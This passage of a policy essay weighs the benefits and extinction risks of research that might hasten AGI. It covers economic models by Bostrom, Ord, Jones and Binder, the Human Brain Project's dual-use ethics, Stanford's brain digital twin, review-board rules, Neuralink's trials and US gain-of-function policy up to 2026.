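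Other critics object to leaving out future generations. One commenter on the forum argued that leaving them out decides the answer in advance, and that any earlier generation that reasoned the same way would have risked humanity's future for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as a whole, but thinks it should be given some weight alongside other views. Another commenter defended it as close to what most people care about, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people, asked directly, did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. The first commenter replied that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Most people probably do care about future generations, though much less than about their own families, and neither of Bostrom's papers models that mix of concerns.

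Bostrom notes in a footnote that his model treats a 20% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 20% of people. Very few people would agree to kill 1.6 billion people so that the rest could live longer. But anyone who cares even a little about the future should prefer those certain deaths to the gamble, because the survivors could carry on. If the certain deaths are plainly unacceptable, it is hard to see why the gamble should be acceptable.

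Other critics also predicted that people would quote the paper as an argument for going faster, despite its disclaimers. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, headed his summary in the newsletter *Import AI 445* "so we should go for it", though he added that a pause might make sense at the very end. Bostrom himself writes that no particular policy follows from his models.

### When progress brings the end closer

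Some people value faster AI as part of faster progress in general. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), the philosopher Toby Ord examines that idea by imagining all of civilisation moved one year ahead, so that people in 2030 live as they would otherwise have lived in 2031. Whether this is good depends on what eventually ends humanity.

Suppose humanity has three years left, in which life has a quality of 1, then 2, then 3, for a total of 6. If progress moves ahead by a year and an asteroid still hits on the original date, people get 2, 3 and 4, for a total of 9. But if a human invention causes the end, progress brings that forward too. People then get only 2 and 3, for a total of 5. In general, with q for the quality of life in a given year, the gain from moving ahead a year is

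q(final) − q(now) if the end date is fixed

−q(now) if progress brings the end forward

Extinction caused by AI belongs to the second case. Ord does not try to judge which case is more likely, but the two formulas can be combined. If π is the chance that progress brings the end forward, faster progress is good on average when (1 − π) · q(final) is greater than q(now). If life will eventually be ten times as good as it is today, this holds for any π below 90%. So the possibility that progress will cause extinction doesn't by itself make faster progress bad.

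But this assumes that going faster changes only when the end comes, not the chance of reaching a good future. Neuroscience that speeds up AI also wouldn't move civilisation ahead evenly. Ord calls such uneven changes differential progress, and his argument gives no reason to assume they are good. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) also treats extinction as the main crux in its model.

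The economist Charles Jones asked how much danger greater wealth could justify. In Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI makes consumption grow by a fraction g each year but also has a chance δ each year of killing everyone. Society can switch it off for good whenever it likes and keep the wealth it has gained. It should do so when

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = g / δ

In his main example, AI raises growth (g) to 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction (δ), so society should stop using it when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. For an American, a year of life is already worth about six. The ratio rises as people get richer because extra consumption adds less to their lives, as a second car adds less than the first, while death would still take away everything.

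How long society should run the AI depends heavily on how quickly well-being rises with consumption. If well-being grows with the logarithm of consumption, as economists often assume, society should run the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster (a curvature of 2 instead of 1), society should stop after four or five years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%.

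Jones found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also makes them live longer, because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra possessions. The case for taking risks therefore depends mostly on cures, and it is much weaker if AI makes people rich without extending their lives. Houlden (2024) extended the model in *‘The AI Dilemma’* by also letting society pause AI to work on safety. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, he reported that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

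### Converting days into risk

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. If advanced AI ended all deaths on the day it arrived, bringing it forward by a year would save 60 million lives. Each added percentage point of extinction risk would cause an expected 82 million deaths. By this rough estimate, a year gained would offset at most about 0.73 percentage points of added risk, if all lives count equally.

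The LessWrong memo estimated that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring AGI forward by 0.8 days. At this rate, that would save about 130,000 lives and offset about 0.0016 percentage points of added risk, or one chance in 62,000. The cost would be about $760 per life, which would make emulation research an excellent charity, though the benefit would come from earlier AGI and not from emulations.

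But if each year of earlier arrival also adds one percentage point of risk, arriving 0.8 days earlier would cause about 180,000 deaths on average, more than it would prevent. The break-even rate is 0.73 percentage points a year. Someone who expects safety research to remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year should therefore want AGI later if the risk is now above about 7%, and sooner if it is below that. This holds even though the calculation ignores future people and makes a very generous assumption about AI.

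Less generous assumptions change the rate as follows. The inputs in the three middle rows are only illustrations.

| Assumption | Risk offset by one year (percentage points) | Risk offset by 0.8 days (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI ends all deaths, and only people now alive count | 0.73 | 0.0016 |
| Those saved gain 10 years each, while extinction costs 40 each | 0.18 | 0.0004 |
| AI has a 30% chance of ending deaths | 0.22 | 0.0005 |
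| 100 billion future people also count | 0.06 | 0.0001 |
| Humanity could flourish for a billion years | 0.0000001 | 0.0000000002 |

Counting years of life instead of lives matters only if AI does little against ageing. Most people who die in a given year are old, so curing whatever was about to kill them might give them ten more years. If AI made them young again, a rescued 80-year-old would gain as much as a child, and the rate would stay at 0.73. A slow rollout of new treatments wouldn't change the rate either, if starting the rollout earlier also meant finishing it earlier.

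The table leaves out improvements in the lives of people who weren't going to die. Suppose AI made life twice as good. Getting it a year early would give everyone the equivalent of one extra year of life at today's quality. If people still had 40 years left, this would offset another 1.25 percentage points of risk, more than avoiding all those deaths would offset. If they had 1,400 years left, it would offset only about 0.04 points, because they would lose so much more in an extinction.

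### When delay adds risk and when it buys safety

Waiting can also be dangerous for future generations, because something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs this background danger against the one-off danger of launching AGI. Let h be the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, which a successful AGI would remove. If the risk from AGI falls exponentially, as in Bostrom's model, the best time to launch is when it reaches

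P = h / (h + r)

If h is 0.1% (an invented figure) and safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, P is about 0.9%. The risk would take about 38 years to fall from 50% to that level, compared with a wait of 9.4 years in Bostrom's model. The only real difference is that Bostrom counts every death during the wait, while Binder's rule counts only human extinction.

The acceptable risk rises if other dangers are greater or safety research is slower, and Binder was surprised at how easily it reached a few percent. He also noticed that selfish people who want to survive should accept more risk than humanity as a whole should. Giving them better safety techniques might therefore make them launch sooner, which would cancel some of the benefit.

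A delay can also make AI itself more dangerous. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) warns of a hardware overhang, in which chips keep improving while AI development is paused, so AI may advance too suddenly for people to adapt once development resumes. Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could go wrong. Work could move to less careful developers or to secret military programmes, and an early pause that seemed pointless could make people unwilling to accept a later one. A worldwide ban might need so much surveillance that it encouraged tyranny, or it might never end.

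He thinks the least dangerous pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead on safety work. This needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up, but he puts current leads at only a few months. A pause by one government could last longer, but would probably exempt the military. An international agreement could cover the military too if inspectors could verify compliance.

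Choosing not to fund risky brain research avoids most of these dangers. It needs no treaty or police, and it lets a less careful rival take the lead only if someone else funds the same work. But it delays AGI only slightly, and the delay comes before AGI exists, when Bostrom expects an extra month to improve safety less than it would just afterwards.

Ordinary medicine can reduce the harm of waiting for AGI. Bostrom calculates that if, within five years, ageing bodies declined 90% more slowly, people would lose less by waiting 50 years for AGI than they now lose by waiting ten. He doesn't estimate how likely this slowdown is, which is a serious gap because it would change his conclusions more than most of the factors he models. By the same reasoning, a treatment for dementia could reduce the need to hurry towards AGI, yet people who argue for riskier neuroscience usually cite both medical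 benefits and faster AI in its favour.

### The calls of 2026 to slow down

Early in 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, ended his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* with "We have no time to lose." Haggstrom read this as the attitude of a man in a race and feared that Bostrom's paper would encourage him. But in September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked for "an extra year or two". The news agency ANI reported that he proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry-wide effort to coordinate the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right," and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing.

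Others opposed slowing down. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns. The Associated Press reported at the end of September that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

Waiting an extra year or two would mean at most 60 to 120 million more deaths. By the exchange rate above, the wait would have to reduce the risk of extinction by 0.73 to 1.5 percentage points to be worthwhile for people now alive. If safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the first year would reduce a 20% risk by two points, which is enough, but a 5% risk by only half a point, which isn't. On the impersonal view, almost any reduction would justify the wait.

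Amodei's request is also close to the pauses that do best in Bostrom's models, though Bostrom would leave most of the pause until AGI exists. The harder problem is making sure a slowdown reduces the risk at all. If only the more careful companies slow down, they give up their lead, and with it the time they could have spent on safety late in development. Coordination is meant to prevent this, but an agreement among American companies wouldn't bind their foreign competitors.

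A one-year slowdown would also be about 450 times as long as the 0.8 days that $100 million of emulation research might save. At the memo's rate, offsetting that slowdown would take about $46 billion of such research. Only a rare discovery, such as a learning algorithm far better than today's, could make brain research affect the date of AGI as much as an agreement between the leading developers would.

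## How brain research is reviewed: the Human Brain Project and implant trials

Before a brain study goes ahead, funders ask whether the science is worth the money and sometimes whether anyone could misuse it. Regulators and ethics committees ask what might happen to the volunteers. None of these reviewers use models like Bostrom's, and hardly anyone has the job of asking whether a study would bring AGI closer.

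### Europe's attempt to simulate a human brain

The Human Brain Project (HBP), which ran from 2013 to 2023, was the European Union's attempt to simulate a human brain on a supercomputer. The neuroscientist Henry Markram led it at first. *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026) describes a 2009 TED talk in which Markram said that if his earlier Blue Brain Project succeeded, he would send a hologram of an emulated brain to the same audience ten years later. The HBP's planners also promised new kinds of computer that would work more like a brain and use far less energy, so they justified public funding partly by the benefits to computing, alongside those to neuroscience and medicine.

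The Human Brain Project planned to spend about €1.19 billion over ten years but received about €607 million, including €406 million from the EU. The LessWrong memo's formula implies that spending that much on typical neuroscience would bring AGI forward by roughly five days.

In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter about the Human Brain Project, and over 800 people eventually signed it. The project's leaders had just dropped most research on cognition from its core plan. The signatories thought the project was too narrow, badly run and likely to fail. They asked for an independent review of its science and management, and threatened to boycott the project if the Commission refused. They were worried about wasted money. The possibility that the project would succeed and make AI more dangerous doesn't seem to have played any part in the dispute.

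In 2015 the project's board dissolved the three-man committee through which Markram had led it, and the HBP turned partly to the more modest aim of building databases and software for other neuroscientists. Mineault, who was also lead author on the roadmap on neuroscience for AI safety, thinks outsiders could have predicted the trouble. More than a hundred institutions took part, so the project needed a leader with a clear and achievable plan. It also set out to simulate details of cells that nobody could yet measure, without intending to build the tools to measure them. Projects that did build such tools achieved much more in the same decade. When the collaboration later published one of its large simulations, the journal's reviewers judged the results solid but thought a much smaller part of the model would probably have produced them too.

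Banks's *Mapping the Impossible* describes the HBP more favourably, as a long investment that is starting to produce results. The project left a detailed atlas of the human brain and a public platform, EBRAINS, for sharing data and models. Its researchers also built personalised brain models that may help surgeons find where a patient's seizures begin, and French hospitals have tested these models in a trial with several hundred patients.

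The project's main computing results were two neuromorphic machines. SpiNNaker, in Manchester, has a million simple processor cores that send each other small messages in place of spikes, and it runs at about the speed of a real brain. BrainScaleS, in Heidelberg, uses analogue circuits whose voltages behave like a neuron's. Its current version runs about a thousand times faster than biology, so it could simulate a day of learning in about 86 seconds. That could be very useful for studying slow changes in synapses, if researchers knew which rules to put in. But engineers had started both machines years before the HBP, so the project contributed only by enlarging them and opening them to more users. Developers of leading AI models still use graphics processors and similar chips, so this part of the project has sped up AI by close to zero so far, even though better computing was one of the reasons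 for funding it.

### The opinion on dual use

The Human Brain Project took misuse more seriously than most research projects do. "Dual use" traditionally means that a technology has both civilian and military uses. *Ethics and Society in Brain Research* (2023) explains that the project's ethics team found this definition too simple, because armies and civilian bodies often fund the same research and people disagree about what counts as misuse. The team preferred to ask about harmful political, security, intelligence and military uses. *The Limits of Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, applies the same idea to the American BRAIN Initiative. MICrONS, which an intelligence agency paid for, would have been an obvious candidate for this scrutiny.

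On 21 December 2018, the HBP's ethics and society group published an opinion on military and intelligence uses of neuroscience. According to Research Professional News, the group recommended stronger oversight of these uses and warned that smaller organisations, as well as states, might misuse neuroscience. It also admitted that open science makes it harder to manage how people apply brain research. This is awkward for a public project, because a brain model it shares openly with a hospital in Marseille is also available to a weapons laboratory.

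The group's remit included AI. Its definition of worrying research included brain-inspired advances in computing, and covered both uses that threaten people's safety and research that scientists do without responsible regard for such uses. The Danish Board of Technology's *Dual use, future computing, neurorobotics and the Human Brain Project* describes a 2016 expert seminar whose participants included Vincent Müller, a philosopher who, with Bostrom, had surveyed AI experts about the risks of superintelligence. Several other participants came from biological arms control. The project also consulted 2,289 people in 12 countries, according to the Board's *Citizens consulted on how to deal with possible dual use*, and the Board's *Citizen workshops* lists future uses of AI in medicine and neuroscience among the topics they discussed.

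But the definition fits some AI risks much better than others. It would plainly cover an army using a brain-inspired algorithm to guide autonomous weapons. But if a civilian laboratory published the cortex's learning rule and a company used it to build an AGI that nobody could control, the case would fall outside the four areas, because no army, spy agency or political party would have misused anything. Yet this is the case that matters most to the critic of emulation research. A later online tool for researchers, the Human Brain Project's *Dual Use of Concern and Misuse*, adds "other purposes" to the list, which makes it easier to include such a case.

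After the opinion came out, the HBP set up a working group to evaluate research across the project and spread the recommendations, according to the Danish Board of Technology's *Responsible use of brain research and super computing technologies*. A chapter by one of the group's co-chairs, *Governance of dual-use research in the EU*, draws on her two years helping to build the system. The ethics team also invited the scientists and engineers whose work seemed most likely to cause concern to workshops, where they wrote science-fiction-like scenarios together. In *Experimentation, learning, and dialogue*, members of the team complain that "responsible research" often shrinks to legal compliance. They wanted researchers to anticipate problems, reflect on them, involve other people and then act, and found that mixing these activities loosely worked better than doing them in sequence.

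This approach depends on persuasion. A scientist who has imagined how a discovery might go wrong may well choose a different experiment, but a group with these tasks can do little about a scientist who doesn't. The approach would also have been more useful if the HBP had come closer to its goal, because an ethics team has few hard decisions to make about a simulation of rat cortex that does very little.

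### Stanford's digital twin

On 2 November 2026 Stanford University's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced a new attempt to model the human brain in a computer. Markram's team wanted to assemble a brain from its parts, but Stanford's researchers will record the activity of whole brains and train a neural network to predict it. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), they hope to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife Mary and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are paying for the project, and Stanford won't say how much they are giving.

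The researchers will use two instruments, because each makes up for a weakness of the other. A 7-tesla MRI scanner locates activity to within about a millimetre, but it detects changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind the neurons' activity by several seconds. A helmet of magnetic sensors picks up the tiny magnetic fields that active neurons produce outside the head. It times this activity to the millisecond but is poor at showing where it came from. In the first of ten planned experiments, volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, pay attention to parts of them, and describe what they remember.

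The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) makes the most ambitious claim. The team proposes that a model required to match both kinds of recording and people's behaviour will show brain activity in finer detail than either instrument can, and might even rival recordings from electrodes inside the brain.

This could work to some extent, since combining two blurred pictures of the same thing can give a sharper one. But a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains tens of thousands of cells. If two neighbouring groups of cells produce a combined signal of 10, they could be contributing 5 and 5 or 3 and 7, so a model that gets the total right may still get each group wrong. The institute plans to test its models on new tasks, on other laboratories' data and against simpler models, which would show whether they predict well. The researchers would need recordings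 from inside the brain to find out whether the hidden detail is correct.

The Transmitter reports that Meta and Neuralink are among those making similar models. Researchers also dispute whether such models explain the brain, and Mineault and the neuroscientist Bing Wen Brunton have debated in print whether an explanation has to include the body. In a separate review, summarised in The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and his co-authors reserve the term "digital twin" for a model of one living person that is continually updated with new measurements of that person. By this stricter standard, a model of 100 people's brains isn't a digital twin. Zhang and his co-authors think measurement limits digital twins more than computing power does.

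The Stanford team expects the project to benefit research and medicine. Interviewed for *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026), Daniel Yamins, one of the project's researchers, asked which part of a diseased brain doctors should stimulate to make it healthy. The institute also hopes to work out basic principles of neural circuits, which AI developers might want. But the recordings are too coarse to show individual synapses changing, so they are unlikely to reveal the brain's learning rule. The model would learn by the usual AI methods, so the project is another case of neuroscience borrowing from AI.

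As of November 2026, the researchers were waiting for approval from an institutional review board before they could recruit anyone.

### What a review board counts

American review boards mostly follow the Common Rule, a policy on human subjects research that many federal departments share. It requires boards to weigh the risks to subjects against the benefits to those subjects and the importance of the knowledge the research may produce (Code of Federal Regulations, *Protection of Human Subjects*, 2021, section 46.111(a)(2)).

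The benefits to subjects can be zero. Otherwise no healthy person could volunteer for a brain scan that helps only other people.

Review boards count only the risks that the research adds. Surgeons sometimes put electrodes into the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find out where their seizures start. If a scientist asks such a patient to look at photographs for two hours while the electrodes record single neurons, the board should ignore the danger of the surgery, because the patient would have had the surgery anyway. It should count the two hours, any extra electrodes and the risk to privacy. Scientists get some of their best recordings of human neurons this way, at very little added risk.

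The Stanford study should pass the test easily. The helmet only detects magnetic fields. The scanner can make people dizzy and is dangerous for people with certain metal implants, but staff can screen for those. Privacy is probably a bigger concern, since the institute wants to share its data with researchers worldwide, though it says it will control access to some of the data.

Since 1981, the rule has also required boards to exclude the long-range effects of applying the knowledge when they assess risks. This imbalance can bias a decision toward or against approval.

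Suppose a study would do its subjects 1 unit of expected harm, yield knowledge worth 5 units to medicine, and speed up AI in a way that costs everyone 20. The board compares 5 with 1 and approves the study, although the full total is −16. Now suppose a study would do its subjects 10 units of harm and its medical value is still 5. It ought to fail. But its sponsors might say that it would also speed up AI, which they value at 20. Nothing in the rule forbids the board to count this as part of the importance of the knowledge, in which case 25 exceeds 10 and the study passes. If somebody objected that faster AI is dangerous, the board would have to set the objection aside. The argument for riskier research can thus get into the review while the main reply to it can't. (Whether any board has actually reasoned like this is hard to know, because boards rarely publish their discussions.)

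There are decent reasons for the rule. Its example of a long-range effect is the effect of research on public policy. Without the rule, a board that disliked a welfare reform could block a study because the findings might support the reform. Review boards are also local committees of scientists and laypeople who know about consent forms and side effects. They have no special ability to predict when AGI will arrive, and if they could reject studies based on such predictions, their decisions would probably be close to random.

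This division of labour makes sense only if someone else considers the wider dangers. The American government has separate rules for the wider dangers of some pathogen research, but there is no equivalent for brain research that might speed up AI. The HBP's ethics group looked at long-range effects, but only those of its own project. Even the broader duty that SACHRP recommends would cover only research staff and the communities where subjects live, not the future generations whose interests count most on the impersonal view.

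Most of the research that worries the critic of emulation wouldn't reach a review board. MICrONS used a mouse, and animal research goes to committees that consider the animal's pain. Flourish plans to use private money to study cortex under electron microscopes. The Common Rule covers studies of living people that a federal department conducts or supports, though many universities apply it to all their human research. A company can therefore look for the algorithm of intelligence in animal tissue without anyone's permission, even though a scientist has to wait for approval to show films to 100 volunteers.

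### Neuralink and the wish to keep up with AI

Elon Musk argues that AI is a reason to develop brain implants. He founded Neuralink in 2016 to make brain-computer interfaces, which let people control computers with their brain activity. He believes AI will leave people behind even if it is friendly, partly because people can communicate with computers only as fast as they can type or talk. He thinks a fast enough implant would let them merge with AI and keep up. *The Merge*, Vance's profile of Neuralink's first patient, presents this merger as something Musk really expects. If he is right, AI is also a reason to take risks with brain surgery, and the faster AI advances, the stronger that reason becomes.

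Neuralink's results so far don't strongly support the idea that implants would help healthy people communicate with AI faster. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) gives the company's own figures, in which an able-bodied person with a mouse transmits about 8 to 10 bits a second and several of Neuralink's participants have reached that range. This is a great benefit to someone who can't move their hands. But speech carries about 39 bits a second by the estimate in Mineault and colleagues' roadmap, so a healthy person who wants to communicate with an AI faster could do so by talking. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech, who count information more strictly, estimate that people do almost everything, including speaking, at around 10 bits a second. They think the brain itself sets this limit. If so, a faster connection would help very little.

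Neuralink's implant, the N1, sits in the skull, and a surgical robot pushes its thin, flexible threads into the brain. The company asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test it in people in early 2022, and the FDA refused. In March 2023 Reuters, citing current and former employees, reported that the agency had raised dozens of issues. The main ones were the lithium battery, the chance that the threads would move to other parts of the brain, and whether surgeons could remove the device without damaging tissue. According to Reuters, the FDA approves about two thirds of such requests the first time.

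The FDA gave permission in May 2023, and in January 2024 surgeons implanted the device in Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed in a diving accident. Within weeks many of the threads had pulled out of his brain, and he lost some of his control over the cursor. Neuralink changed its software to get more out of the remaining electrodes, and his performance recovered. Reuters later reported that the company had known from animal tests that threads might retract, and had thought the risk too small to justify a new design. The surgeons changed their procedure for later patients. Neuralink now says signals improved in 18 of the next 20 participants.

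By 28 January 2026 there were 21 participants, and Neuralink said the device had caused none of them serious harm. This is encouraging, but the claim comes from the company and covers few people. Even if the true rate of serious harm were 13%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 21 people. The claim also depends on the definition of serious harm, which apparently excluded Arbaugh's retracted threads because he needed no further surgery and had no lasting injury.

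In November 2026 the FDA approved what Neuralink calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the United States. A pivotal trial is the main study a company relies on when it applies to sell a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company now has more than 30 participants and that people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, may be eligible for the trial. The device is still experimental. According to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026), researchers will follow each participant for 24 months, so someone who got an implant in December 2026 would finish at the end of 2028. If AGI arrives within five to ten years, as the memo predicts, implants are very unlikely to be common among healthy people by then.

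### When brain surgery is worth the risk

The FDA's test for a device trial is close to the Common Rule's. The agency can refuse a trial if it has reason to believe that the benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge to be gained don't outweigh the risks. Its reviewers also consider which other treatments are available, how the researchers will limit harm, and how much risk patients are willing to take. They don't reduce these factors to one number, but a hypothetical example shows why a disability makes such a difference.

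Suppose the surgery has a 2% chance of causing a serious bleed that would take ten good years from the patient. The expected loss is 0.2 years. If the implant makes a paralysed person's life 10% better for five years, the expected gain is 0.5 years, so the operation is worthwhile. A healthy person who can already use a mouse gains nothing and loses 0.2 years on average. The implant would have to make the healthy person's life 4% better for five years to offset that loss. If a paralysed person's implant stops working after a month, the gain falls to less than 0.01 years. Retracting threads are therefore a safety problem even when they injure nobody, because the patient has taken the risk of surgery for almost no benefit.

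Musk's argument about AI has no obvious place in this calculation. The trial is for people with ALS, and being able to communicate would be just as valuable to them if AI didn't exist. A company could argue that the knowledge is important because people will one day need to merge with machines, but there is no public sign that Neuralink has asked the FDA to count this or that the FDA has done so. Counting it would also be uncomfortable, because paralysed volunteers would be taking extra risks so that healthy people could later have a better product.

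The argument can still affect how much risk subjects face, because a company makes many decisions before a regulator sees them. Someone who believes humanity is in a race with AI has a reason to hurry. Reuters reported in December 2022 that Neuralink's experiments had killed about 1,500 animals since 2018, and that some employees blamed pressure from Musk for botched operations and unnecessary deaths. Government inspectors later said the only breach of animal welfare rules they had found was one in 2019 that the company had already reported. The FDA's refusal in 2022 suggests a regulator can slow down a company in a hurry, at least where the danger is to the company's own patients.

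### UNESCO's recommendation

In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and culture, adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, the first worldwide standard on the subject. It covers consumer gadgets as well as medical implants, and it treats brain data as especially sensitive because it might reveal things a person never chose to disclose. UNESCO advises against using neurotechnology on children except for treatment, and warns employers not to use it to monitor workers' productivity.

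This adds harms that the FDA's test and the Common Rule handle poorly, since most people who buy a headband that reads brain waves are not research subjects. It also bears on Musk's argument. If implants did help people keep up with AI, workers might feel they had to get one to keep their jobs, and their consent would mean much less than Arbaugh's did. But the recommendation treats AI mainly as the technology that makes brain data readable. It is meant to protect people's minds, and gives a funder little help in deciding whether a study of the cortex would make AGI arrive too soon.

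UNESCO's recommendation will probably have little influence on Neuralink in the United States, which announced in 2025 that it would leave the organization at the end of 2026. Neuralink also has trials in Canada, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, where governments could still write parts of the recommendation into law.

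## How policy weighs dangerous pathogen research

The US government has repeatedly stopped funding some experiments on viruses because an accident or misuse could harm people worldwide. Pathogen policy therefore shows how officials weigh the speed of science against a possible catastrophe.

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Most of it is harmless, such as altering yeast to make a drug. The dispute is about experiments that make a germ more dangerous, for example by helping it spread. Defenders say these experiments show which wild viruses to watch and help people prepare vaccines. Critics think the benefits are small and that a single escape could start a pandemic.

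### From two papers to a funding ban

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, wanted to publish studies of H5N1 bird flu. Each had made a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had helped fund both studies.

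That December, a federal advisory board on biosecurity asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. But nobody had a workable way to share those details with public health researchers while keeping them from everyone else, and participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both appeared in full that year.

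The board became involved after the experiments were finished, so it could only advise on who should read about them. Later policies moved the decision earlier, to when a funder chooses whether to pay for the research.

| Date | What the policy covered | Who decided | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed germs and toxins | Funding agencies, joined by researchers' own institutions under a 2014 policy | Weigh risks against benefits and plan precautions |
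| October 2014 | Work likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals | The White House, with exceptions from agency heads | No new funding unless the work was urgent for public health or national security |
| December 2017 | Work likely to create or use a strengthened virus that could cause a pandemic | Health department agencies, after a departmental panel had reviewed the proposal | Eight criteria, including that the benefits justify the risks and no safer method would do |
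| May 2024 | Nine kinds of experiment on a longer list of agents, plus strengthened pandemic pathogens | Institutions and funding agencies, with departmental review of the most dangerous work | Weigh risks against benefits and approve a plan to reduce the risks |
| May 2025 | Dangerous gain-of-function research on any germ | The president, by executive order | End funding in countries such as China and suspend it elsewhere until a new policy was ready |
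| July 2026 | Seven dangerous outcomes in any germ | Researchers, institutions, agencies and a new review body | Ban the work if it could seriously harm society, and review borderline cases |

The 2014 pause followed several accidents at federal laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax. During the pause, the NIH commissioned a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to analyse the risks and benefits of the research. Because there was little reliable data on laboratory accidents, Gryphon's final 2016 analysis mostly estimated how much riskier an altered virus would be than a natural one. Gryphon described the benefits in words rather than numbers.

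This made the results hard to use. If an altered virus is ten times as likely as the natural one to start a pandemic, the work might be acceptable when the natural virus's chance is one in a billion, but surely not when it is one in a thousand. Even if the natural virus's chance had been known, nobody could have subtracted the risks from the benefits, because the benefits had no unit. The advisory board concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight, and that conclusion became the basis of the 2017 framework. Very few proposals reached the panel, because the NIH first had to decide that a project met the definition.

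The 2024 policy would have covered more research. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Trump signed his executive order the day before. The order allowed 120 days to revise or replace the policy, but the White House took more than fourteen months. In the meantime, the NIH applied the order through two notices to researchers, which are listed in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

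### The 2026 policy

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for projects that aim at any of seven outcomes, or run a substantial risk of causing one, if serious harm to society could follow. The outcomes include making a germ spread more easily, resist treatment or infect new species. The ban also covers mirror organisms, which are microbes made of mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Nobody has made one, so the government has banned this work based only on a forecast. A surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals would count as serious harm, so the threshold is well below extinction.

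Earlier rules relied heavily on lists of germs. The new policy is based instead on what the research might lead to, as Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of such experiments, welcomes the change because no list could cover everything biologists will come up with. He writes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that the ban includes experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. So within fifteen years the government went from funding this work to refusing to fund it.

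Borderline projects can still receive funding. Researchers must state in writing whether their work might produce one of the seven outcomes. If it might, they and a local committee of at least five experts assess the risks and benefits and change the experiments to prevent that outcome. A single national body of officials and outside experts then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. This body can also check up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers said their work was harmless. A researcher who unexpectedly gets a dangerous result must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years.

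Reviewers have little left to weigh for the banned research, because the government has already decided that the benefits are too small. A footnote tells reviewers to consider possible new medicines, but it gives no method for doing so. The policy also sets no numerical limit on risk. An outcome counts as a real possibility if experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", a phrase each reviewer can interpret differently.

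A ban could also lead to deaths if the research would have given early warning of a natural pandemic. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that infectious disease experts fear the limits will leave the country less prepared. The government responds that the policy doesn't forbid work on essential vaccines and treatments. Which side is right depends on how often the banned experiments would have been the only way to learn something useful, and Gryphon didn't estimate this in its analysis.

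As of December 2026 the ban is in force, but researchers with borderline projects may still be waiting, because the 2025 suspension continues until agencies issue their guidance and set up the review process. The guidance is due by 16 January 2027.

### Clancy's model of faster science

Pathogen policy restricts a small part of biology. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) asks whether speeding up science as a whole would do more good than harm. He wrote the report as a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that was considering whether to fund faster science.

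He compares the world as it is with one in which all science pauses for a year. The pause delays gains in income and health, but it also delays what he calls the time of perils, when small groups of people can engineer viruses deadlier than any in nature.

He estimates that a year of science raises incomes by 0.25% in all later years and adds about ten weeks to the average life. But a discovery takes about 20 years to become a useful technology in rich countries and another 54 to reach the average person in the world, while an engineered virus could spread everywhere within weeks.

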